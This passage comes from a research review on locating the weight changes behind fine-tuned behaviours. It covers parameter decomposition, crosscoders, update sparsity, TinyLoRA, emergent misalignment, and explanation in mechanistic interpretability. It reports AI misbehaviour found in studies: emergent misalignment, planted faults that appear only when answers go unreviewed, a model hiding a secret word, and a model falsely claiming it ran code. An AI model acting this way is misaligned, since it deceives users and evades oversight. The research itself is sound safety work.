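- Removing the unnecessary ones, partly or completely and in any combination, should leave the output almost unchanged.
- Each part should be simple, which the method encourages by restricting parts to rank one and penalising those that too many inputs need.

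A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, giving a number g between 0 and 1. The third requirement is that multiplying each part by any number between its g and 1 has little effect on the output. There are too many combinations of multipliers to try them all, so the method tests some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for others that change the output as much as possible. This search is why the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition.

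Testing "any combination" matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once would miss them. Removing either one alone reveals that the network was using it. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a more serious way to cheat, in which a decomposition has a separate part for every training text, with that part alone reproducing the model's output and all the others counted as unnecessary. Such a decomposition would score perfectly but be no more than a lookup table. The adversary defeats it by switching some of the other parts back on.

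Two related methods from 2025 had worked only on smaller problems. The first needed a lot of compute. The second, which researchers had applied to toy models and one layer of a small GPT-2, tested only random removals. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary and the penalty on parts that many inputs need, and decomposed nearly all of a language model's weight matrices at once.

That model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The decomposition has about 10,000 parts, of which an average token needs 205. In the attention layers, no query or key part belongs to just one head. One pair of parts in the second attention layer makes tokens attend to the words just before them. The pair does this in several heads, although looking at each head separately suggests that the function belongs mainly to one. When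 they removed the query part of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other query parts had little effect. In this case, a function spread over several heads is compact in other units.

Tracing a whole answer is harder. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts behind this prediction, counting a part separately at each token where the model needs it. A search without the adversary returned six. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. Keeping only these six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, but when the adversary could switch other parts back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary returned 150 parts, but the adversary still lowered the probability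 to 0.443.

The six parts are sufficient only because everything that would have favoured another word is gone. A small graft might do well for the same reason, because restoring the other weights also removes any changes that work against the behaviour.

In the second case, the model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547 after an opening bracket and the letters u and v. Removing one MLP part lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, which suggests that it still represented that a bracket was open, but not which kind. The full account again involved about 150 parts.

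Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They took one part that responds to the first character of an emoticon and replaced its output direction with the one for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA corrections to do the same. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case. Still, when an edit this constrained works as predicted, it is good evidence for the description it was based on. They chose the new direction from their understanding of the part and adjusted only its strength, whereas an optimised edit can succeed almost anywhere in the model.

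The decomposition is only approximate. Scaling every part by its estimated importance raises the model's average loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model reached after 9% of its training. The parts judged unnecessary can also still affect the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of these parts, the divergence between the old and new predictions (0 if identical) was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they have not settled on how much is enough.

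For explaining learning, the larger gap is that they decomposed one finished model rather than a change in parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) suggests combining the two kinds of analysis in future work, and calls this parameter diffing. The idea is attractive because it would show which mechanisms changed, not only which numbers. The paper's own decomposition ties each part of a weight matrix to the activation features that the part reads and writes. It learns from the output of that matrix alone, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers, which should make larger models easier to handle.

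### Features before and after fine-tuning

The most developed methods for comparing models look at activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them, called features. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. At a given token, both models share the same feature strengths f_j, but each has its own directions:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j^base  and  h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j^chat,

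leaving out a constant in each. If d_j^base has shrunk to zero while d_j^chat has not, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Early studies took such features to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features only appear to be new. To keep the number of active features low, the original crosscoder penalizes each feature in proportion to f_j times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can create false positives in two ways.

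The first is shrinkage. Suppose both models have a feature of strength 1, and its direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. For a true length b, the crosscoder learns the length x that minimises (b − x)² + λx, which is b − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the learned length is 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the base model, so the feature wrongly appears to exist only in the chat model.

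The second is duplication, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. The crosscoder can use one feature for the chat model and another for the base model to represent a concept that both models have. The penalty can be exactly the same for two separate features as for one shared feature, because it adds the lengths either way. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

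Their test for both problems finds how much of the supposedly new direction best reproduces the base model's activations, then divides this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as existing only in the chat model, and most of them failed the test. A different crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and has no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Its new features included ones for questions about the model's own experiences, false statements by the user, and several reasons to refuse a request.

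To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations at a middle layer and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap in predictions over the first few words of an answer, and 59% over whole answers. In the better crosscoder, the half of the top 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the early gap, while the other half closed only 6%. This ranking was useless in the original crosscoder. Over whole answers, however, what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as what it captured.

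Crosscoders also work poorly on narrow fine-tuning, which may change only a few rare patterns. Only a limited number of dictionary features can be active, and common patterns take up nearly all of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, also divide the dictionary, and add a loss for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Only features outside the shared part may contribute to that prediction. To make the difference easier to detect, they run both models on answers written by each model.

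Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten fine-tuned models with one to nine billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or become broadly misaligned after narrow training, one had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it, and one had picked up a preference from sequences of numbers. For each model, they took the three features that seemed most specific to it and added or subtracted them while the model generated text. They report finding features that controlled the new behaviour in all these settings, and that their results matched those of the best methods that do not use a dictionary. However, a feature reserved for one model is not necessarily new, because a concept that both models have could still end up in both reserved parts, so these features need the same check for duplicates.

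Even a feature that passes may not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a direction that fine-tuning created from one that already existed but is now active in different situations. This is the main question for the model that learned to answer in German, so Kassem and colleagues also steer the original model with the features they find. If a feature produces the behaviour there too, the original model already had the means to produce it.

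A feature does not identify the weights that changed, but it may help locate them. If d is the feature's direction and ΔW is the change to a matrix that writes to the residual stream at or before the feature's layer, then dᵀΔW shows which of the matrix's inputs now contribute more or less to the feature. Changes further upstream can also alter those inputs, so dᵀΔW can guide where to intervene but is not a complete attribution.

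### Any change is simple in some units

All these methods are open to the objection that we can make any change look simple if we choose the units after seeing it. For example, we could use Δθ itself, however complicated, as the first axis of a new coordinate system. In these coordinates, training changed exactly one number. The same is true of random noise, so we learn nothing about the network merely from finding that a change is compact in *some* units.

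One way to answer this is to count the numbers needed to describe the units. A rank-one change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 8,192 numbers to write down, instead of the nearly 17 million an arbitrary change needs, so it is a real simplification. Using Δθ as an axis doesn't shorten the description, because the axis takes as many numbers to specify as the original list. For the 32-billion-parameter coding model, changing units simplifies the description only a little. Even 20% of the possible directions leave more than a fifth of the squared change unexplained in every kind of matrix, and for a square matrix, writing those directions down takes 40% as many numbers as the matrix itself.

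By this standard, the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues is not compact overall. Each part takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 parts take between 15 and 38 million, while the original matrices contain 28 million. The decomposition is more compact for an individual token, where 205 parts take less than a million numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that the shortest description of the weights may not be the shortest description of the computation, which is what an explanation needs, and that there is no general way to measure how short a description of the computation can be.

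Another safeguard is to test the units on behaviour that played no role in choosing them. The emoji test does this, since its prompts were new. But passing such a test is not always enough. The six parts behind "her" also gave the right pronoun after "The lady lost", yet they were still a seriously incomplete account of how the model produces it.

Random directions are a useful baseline because they sometimes perform nearly as well as learned ones. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) divides activation patterns that represent a task into interpretable directions, then adjusts the strength of each to improve accuracy. Adjusting random directions also improved accuracy. The interpretable directions were clearly better when the patterns came from instructions, but less so when the patterns came from worked examples. Shi and colleagues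 report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A feature with a convincing description is therefore weak evidence by itself. For the CLIP directions, a good baseline would be to give the same language model directions from an unrelated fine-tuning run and count how many it judges relevant to flowers.

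Finally, units that belong to the network should reappear when the analysis starts from a different random seed. SVD gives the same answer for a given matrix unless two singular values are equal, so only the fine-tuning seed matters there. Crosscoders and parameter decompositions also start from random values, so they need to be repeated with different seeds for both the fine-tuning and the analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a related check by giving their method between half and four times the usual number of parts. It always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them by a stricter count, whereas the dictionary methods they compared it with used nearly every feature available. The stable number is encouraging, but two decompositions could use the same number of parts and still divide the weights differently.

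Repeating the fine-tuning is the more informative test for a claim about learning. Two runs can produce weight differences that have almost nothing in common except one small component. If that component recurs across runs, and reverting it removes the behaviour each time, our choice of units can't explain why it recurs.

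## Which learned behaviours depend on small changes?

Researchers have found very small parameter changes behind some learned behaviours, but their figures are hard to compare. Some studies count the weights that differed after training, some count the parameters that training could adjust, and others count the directions along which a matrix changed.

### Few weights, but in every layer

Reinforcement learning left more than two thirds of the weights unchanged in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and only the layer normalizations hardly changed. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports the same even spread for single training steps, each of which alters less than 1% of the weights.

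The change to each matrix was close to full rank even though few weights changed. For example, changing every diagonal entry of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns alters only one weight in 4,096, or about 0.02%. The change still has the maximum rank of 4,096, because each altered weight connects a different input coordinate to a different output coordinate.

Mukherjee and colleagues retrained two of the models from the same starting points, updating only the weights that full training had changed. One model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The restricted version averaged 41.9% on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, against 40.3% for the fully trained version. The other model was trained with a different algorithm, and its restricted version scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, against 69.8%. Changing this subset was therefore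 enough to match full training on these tests, but the team could identify the subset only by running the full training first. Freezing weights that would have ended up where they started also changes the training very little, so we would expect the two versions to be similar.

The subset is partly repeatable. When the team changed only the random seed of a DPO run, about 60% of the weights that had moved in one run also moved in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. However, this overlap may reflect how the original weights are arranged, rather than a special connection between those weights and the learned behaviour. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data. Their changed weights also overlapped more than expected by chance, and formed stripes along the rows or columns of the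 attention matrices. Rotating the original matrices in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged removed the effect.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

Most of these models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that at each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. Rounding hides any change to a weight w smaller than roughly |w|/256.

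For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. The usual training algorithm, Adam, moves each weight at each step by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these experiments, so a single step is far too small to change the 16-bit value. But training programs normally keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps add up. If every step goes the same way, the 16-bit value changes after about 26 steps. If the steps go up and down at random, their total grows only with the square root of their number, so the change takes about 26² ≈ 700 steps. A weight that looks unchanged after several hundred steps may therefore have received a gradient at every step.

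Two further results support this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing the weights in 32 bits largely removed the sparsity without improving performance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that training on 32-bit weights can change all of them.

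Rounding does not explain everything, though. The fixed tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used can miscount unchanged weights, because the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values grows with the size of the weight. Zhu and colleagues recounted with a tolerance proportional to each weight and still found that reinforcement learning left far more weights unchanged (36–92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6–19%). They argue that because the 32-bit copy accumulates small steps, something about the training must also keep pushing some weights across the threshold and not others.

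How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on whether the method is reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself, 91% of the weights stayed the same. When they used DPO on text unlike the model's own, about 7% did. This may be because a model has less to change when it learns from text it already tends to produce. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a similar pattern in behaviour. At the same level of performance, methods that trained on the model's own current answers shifted its output probabilities less than methods that used a fixed set of answers.

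The choice of optimiser affects the number of changed weights even more. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent when training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Fewer than 0.02% of the weights changed, compared with about 9% under AdamW, yet the average score across six benchmarks was about the same (70.0% against 69.5%). Weights with tiny gradients barely move under plain gradient descent, whereas AdamW enlarges their steps. The changed weights were still spread over all the layers, and the change to each matrix had about a quarter of the maximum rank.

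These two algorithms produce models that perform similarly, although one model has hundreds of times as many changed weights as the other. The sparsity is real in the saved model, because a change lost to rounding can't affect its answers. But the number of changed weights depends so heavily on the algorithm and the number format that it is a poor measure of how much change the behaviour needed.

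### Thirteen trained numbers

A more direct way to find out how small a change can be is to limit what training can adjust. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V contain a few of the strongest singular directions of W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, and many matrices share the same ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 13 numbers control the changes to 196 matrices. By comparison, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts a rank-one LoRA for a model of this size at about 2.5 million trained numbers and a rank-32 one at 81 million.

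Reinforcement learning on these 13 numbers brought the model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The size of the gain is unclear because Morris and colleagues report the model's score before this training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Their average over six mathematics benchmarks, which is more informative, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion weights trained. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the full gain, and training 196 gave 87%. But for the related model Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training 196 numbers gave only 29% of the full gain, so the amount of change needed depends on the starting model as well as the task.

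Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is far too little to describe how to solve mathematical problems, and the random matrices contain nothing about mathematics. Nearly all the skill must therefore come from the original weights, with the trained numbers making the model use it more reliably. Morris and colleagues note that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

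Supervised fine-tuning did much worse under the same limit, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn every detail of a worked solution, including the many, such as its wording, that have nothing to do with being right. A reward for a correct answer conveys at most one bit of information per attempt, but that bit is entirely about the task.

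This change takes few values to specify, but it can alter nearly every entry of 196 matrices. It may also differ from the change that unrestricted training would make. TinyLoRA changes each matrix only within its strongest directions, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to avoid the entries that contribute most to those directions. When they let it change only those entries, performance fell markedly. Selecting entries differs from selecting directions, but the contrast is another reason not to infer where a model normally learns something from where it *can* learn it.

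### Emergent misalignment and adapter rank

A small change can also have a broad effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In GPT-4o, it appeared in about 20% of responses.

In 2025, researchers produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. This change is small in rank, but not in every sense. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter with a scaling factor of 256. Under LoRA's usual convention, this multiplies the adapter's correction by 256, whereas the multiplier for the paper's rank-32 adapters is 2.

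Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that Qwen2.5-32B gave fewer misaligned answers when it was fine-tuned at a higher rank. We would expect the opposite if low-rank fine-tuning were just a weaker version of full fine-tuning. They trained the model on the insecure code and asked it eight general questions, sampling 800 answers for each version. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Under full fine-tuning it was 0.3%, no more than in models trained on secure code.

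Even among coherent prose answers, the share of misaligned answers fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. The decline therefore doesn't seem to be only a result of models with higher-rank adapters writing more code, which would leave fewer answers in which misalignment could show. The low rate under full fine-tuning also held across four random seeds and a range of learning rates.

Drake and Eberstadt hypothesise that low-rank training uses a direction that the model already has. They estimated this direction by subtracting the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. Learning to write insecure code only where the training examples do requires a fairly specific change, which a low-rank adapter may be unable to make. Strengthening a general tendency towards bad conduct needs only a simple change, and it also makes insecure code somewhat more likely.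 Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow task separately from that tendency.

Several measurements support this. The cosine between the overall shift in activations and the misalignment direction was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. After training on insecure code, the low-rank weight changes lined up with the direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times after training on secure code. Adding the direction to the activations of another model with the same original training produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it shows that the direction can produce some misalignment in a model without the harmful training.

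The negative cosine under full fine-tuning is weaker evidence because training on secure code also produced it, so it seems to be a general effect of the method. The effect of rank also depends on the model. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment from insecure code was about 2% or less at every rank.

Full fine-tuning can also produce broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good advice. They then kept only the strongest singular directions of the weight difference. Misalignment increased as they kept more directions, and approached the full rate only after they had kept many. Removing the misalignment direction from this model's activations cut the rate from 21% to 10%, while removing a random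 direction had almost no effect. An existing direction can therefore be important to a behaviour even when the weight change that makes the model use that direction is complex.

Trying to block that direction during training unexpectedly increased misalignment. In a seven-billion-parameter model learning from the bad medical advice, steering activations away from the direction raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, whereas steering away from random directions gave 16–19%. Drake and Eberstadt think that training compensated for the steering by strengthening the direction further. They also cite a report by Wang and colleagues that full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o, and suggest that insecure code may be more closely related to general misconduct for that model. This is plausible, but they could not measure it.

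A low-rank change also differs from one that moves the weights only a short distance. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning on the insecure code with a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. As they increased the penalty, the model stopped learning to write insecure code, but misalignment never rose above about 1%.

### Training a random few per cent

If a model already has a tendency that it rarely shows, a small amount of training might bring it out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this by choosing a random fraction p of the parameters and training only those on examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 steps. They measured

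R(p) = score after training the fraction p / score after training all of them,

where the score is another language model's rating of how strongly the behaviour appears.

The experiment used five models of eight billion parameters, each with a different hidden fault, such as endorsing bad reasoning or leaving out warnings. The faults appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard prompting methods for revealing such faults could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. But in four of the five models, training 5% of the parameters on open examples of the model's fault brought it out nearly as strongly as training all the parameters. Training the same models on another model's fault had much less effect. The fifth fault was leaving tasks unfinished, and none of the models learned it well when only 5% of the parameters were trained.

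The team then looked at behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of a frustrating conversation. Training 5% of the entries in a LoRA adapter made it express distress in single answers about as much as training the whole adapter did. Two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, needed at least 25%. In a separate comparison with other models, however, Gemma needed 15–25% for distress, so the threshold for distress is only approximate.

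Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, although other researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. At 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two controls, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. The same search had found no prompts that led to either control behaviour. Both may have been hard to learn because safety training probably works against them, rather than because the model had no tendency towards them. The Greek and bird controls don't have this problem.

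The Greek control also shows that having an ability is not enough. Gemma could presumably write Greek if asked, as Qwen could write German in Loos and Eberle's experiments, where even a rank-one change produced much of the effect. The two results do not conflict, because training a random 5% of an adapter for 100 steps is a different restriction from limiting the change to rank one. R depends on how quickly a model learns under a particular restriction, and does not measure the smallest change that could produce the behaviour.

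The percentages also refer to very different amounts. Five per cent of an eight-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, while 5% of a rank-32 adapter for a model of roughly that size is about four million. Kane and colleagues chose the parameters at random, so their results are evidence against a special location, as are the edits that work in almost any layer.

### The toxic neurons

Training might stop a behaviour with only a few changes, by turning down the units that promote it. In 2024, another Lee and colleagues argued that DPO training that discourages toxic text works mainly by reducing the activation of a few "toxic" neurons, MLP units whose output pushes the model towards offensive words. They traced the reduction to weight changes in earlier layers, so even on this account, training did not make its changes in the neurons where the effect appears.

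*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect on toxicity these neurons explain. The researchers took the 256 neurons in each model whose outputs best matched a direction for toxicity, and kept those that promoted toxic words. In the original model, they then set only these neurons to the activations they had after DPO. This produced just 2.5–24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

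The toxic neurons make up less than 0.05% of all MLP units, so even 2.5% of the effect is at least 50 times their share by number. The original researchers had found units that matter, but most of the reduction came from elsewhere. Examining those neurons alone would not easily have shown that their account was wrong, because the neurons do promote toxic words and DPO does reduce their activation. The error became clear only after someone measured the neurons' share of the total effect.

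### Fast suppression and slow drift

A model may also stop producing a pattern long before it loses what it learned about that pattern. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. In one version, each symbol could be expanded in six equally likely ways. Fine-tuning then used only three of them, without penalising the others.

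The models' use of the deleted rules soon fell from half of all cases to almost none. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the permitted alternatives and used it to predict what came next. Their activations for the deleted rule and the alternatives were still nearly the same. The models' ability to interpret deleted rules declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

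The learning rate η affected suppression and the loss of the underlying representations differently. With Adam, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps if the steps consistently go the same way, and about η√t if they go up and down at random. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for consistent steps and 1/η² for random ones. The time suppression took scaled as 1/η, and the time taken to lose the representations scaled as 1/η².

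Luo and colleagues also separated the two by adding a pull towards the original weights. With this pull, the models stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly but could keep their representations of them. They then changed the loss so that training stopped pushing down outputs that were already very unlikely. The representations still drifted away at the same rate, so continued pressure against the deleted rules was not causing the drift.

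Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in an eight-layer model trained on English and French. After further training on English alone, the model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily if French returned later. There is little evidence from larger models. In two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the effect appeared only in some cases.

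If larger models behave this way, many of the largest weight changes from a long training run may be drift that occurred after the model had learned the behaviour. Comparing the original model with a copy saved soon after the behaviour changed should leave fewer irrelevant changes to search through.

### Switching something on and adding something new

The table compares the main cases. The sizes are in different units, so they show how small each change is in one respect only.

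| Behaviour and model | Size of the change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 trained numbers, affecting 196 matrices | Training all 7.6 billion weights | 66% of the full gain |
| Better mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Under 0.02% of weights, in all layers | About 9% of weights with AdamW | Similar scores |
| Misalignment from insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B | Rank 1 | Full fine-tuning | 10.4% of answers, against 0.3% |
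| Misalignment from bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-32B | Full fine-tuning, many directions | Good medical advice | About 22% of answers, against 1% |
| Expressing distress, Gemma 3 27B | 5% of an adapter | Greek and bird controls, which need at least 25% | Close to training the whole adapter |
| Less toxic text, several models | Activations of under 0.05% of MLP units | All the effects of DPO | 2.5–24% of the reduction |

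Small changes often seem enough to switch on or redirect something the model already has. The mathematics, insecure code and distress cases all fit this, as does Loos and Eberle's finding that new skills depended more than habits on the fine-tuned weights used while the model was answering. But there are exceptions on both sides.

Some changes to existing behaviour are large or widely spread. Training on bad medical advice seems to bring out a tendency the model already has, but full fine-tuning does this through a change along many directions. Reducing toxicity only requires the model to stop doing something, yet most of the effect lies outside the obvious units. Training was unrestricted in both cases, so a smaller change might have been enough. Answering in Greek is a different kind of exception, because the restriction itself slowed the learning.

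A small change can also add new knowledge. A single ROME edit gives a model a new, false fact through a rank-one change to one matrix. But one fact takes little space. Choosing one answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits, and a rank-one change to a large matrix takes thousands of numbers to specify.

The amount of information that training has to add may therefore matter more than whether the behaviour is old or new. Thirteen 16-bit numbers cannot reliably store more than 208 bits of arbitrary information. Random ten-digit phone numbers for 200 people take about 6,600 bits, so no training method could fit them into TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. Similarly, Boglioni and colleagues found that their models did not usefully memorize groups of about 200 invented profiles when only 1% or 2% of the weights could change. In principle, those weights could store far more information than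 the profiles contained, so ordinary training evidently needs many more parameters than the amount of information alone requires.

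## Does locating the change explain the behaviour?

Suppose we found that a rank-one change to a single matrix causes the German answers. Reverting it makes the model answer in English again, and adding it to the original model makes that model answer in German. The change affects almost nothing else, and it recurs when we repeat the training with other random seeds. Nobody has found so clean a change in this model, but if someone did, we would know why it answers in German when its predecessor answered in English. We would still not know how the network turns an English instruction into a German reply, or why training produced this change rather than another that fits the examples equally well.

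### What triggers a behaviour and what set it up

A distinction from the philosophy of mind helps keep these matters apart. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) separates triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is an event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is what makes the trigger have that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

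In the German model, the prompt triggers the answer, but the same prompt used to trigger an answer in English, so it cannot explain why the answer is now in German. The changed weights are enough to explain what the model does now, because it would behave identically if somebody had typed them into the file by hand. Only the training history explains why the model has those weights.

Dretske wanted to show that facts about what a state represents can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger it. Fine-tuning offers a fairly concrete parallel, because a fact about what the training examples say can explain why gradient descent moved the weights as it did. Such claims can be tested. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice and measured how often it told users with urgent symptoms to get immediate help. The rate started at 29%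 and fell by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A copy trained with identical settings on correct advice showed no significant change, so the drop was due to the bad advice rather than to medical fine-tuning in general.

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a common criticism of Dretske's theory, that it explains why a type of mental state causes a type of movement but not what the state's content contributes to each movement. A located weight change has a similar limitation. It explains a model's tendency to answer in German, but to explain why the model began one particular reply in English, we would have to follow its activations during that reply.

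### Is a successful intervention an explanation?

The philosopher John Bickle defends a strong form of reductionism about the brain. According to *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026), he bases reductionist explanations on causal evidence from experiments in which researchers intervene on cells and molecules and track the effect on behaviour. One tool for this is optogenetics, which controls chosen neurons with light. By Bickle's standard, if reverting one weight change made the German answers disappear, that would explain them.

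Mechanists such as William Bechtel and Carl Craver ask for more than location, because they think parts explain a behaviour only through how they are organized. Bechtel argues that researchers must study whole systems to show how the parts form a mechanism. Craver describes experiments that intervene at one level of a mechanism and measure the result at another, which can identify a component and show where it fits. Reverting a parameter change is an experiment of this kind, but it reveals little about where the component fits.

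For example, reversion and retention cannot distinguish a part that always contributes from a backup that takes over only when another part fails. Telling them apart requires holding the backup's activation fixed while reverting the other part. Bickle could rightly reply that this is just another low-level intervention. But nobody would choose it without some idea of how the parts might be organized, so the mechanists seem to have the stronger argument.

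Mace and colleagues defend reductionism as a method and urge neuroscientists to keep intervening on cells and molecules, but they consider reductionist explanations of memory premature and probably insufficient. One of their reasons is the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Biologists know the composition of its nervous system in great detail but still can't explain well how that structure produces the worm's behaviour. Mace and colleagues argue that even a complete simulation of the worm would not by itself be an explanation.

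Their main example is the search for the engram, the physical trace of a memory. Some neuroscientists place it in the strength of synapses, others in molecules inside the cells, and others in groups of neurons spread across the brain. Each view has experimental support. For instance, reactivating the neurons that were active during learning can bring back the learned behaviour, and fear memories in rodents can return even after researchers chemically reverse the strengthening of the synapses. Reactivation might work through synapses or molecules, so its success does not refute the synaptic or molecular view.

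Mace and colleagues call it speculative to claim, as a committed reductionist might, that the explanations will come once we know the cells and molecules better. Artificial networks give a stronger reason to doubt it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that we know every weight of a network exactly and can intervene anywhere, yet still don't understand the system. They treat networks as a model case of the pitfalls of reductionism. Missing data cannot be the obstacle, because a network's file is already a perfect simulation of the network.

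Mace and colleagues suggest redefining the engram by what it does, as a "causal motif", a recurring causal pattern that links a learning event to later behaviour and that different structures can implement. The idea suits artificial networks, where two training runs may produce the same behaviour through almost unrelated weight changes. But it may only rename the problem, since every network that has learned to answer in German contains something that links the training to the German answers. A motif explains the behaviour only if it specifies steps that an experiment could show to be wrong.

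### Can millions of weights have a short explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that such steps exist in a form people could understand, at least for networks that do complicated things. They observe that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and they say nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

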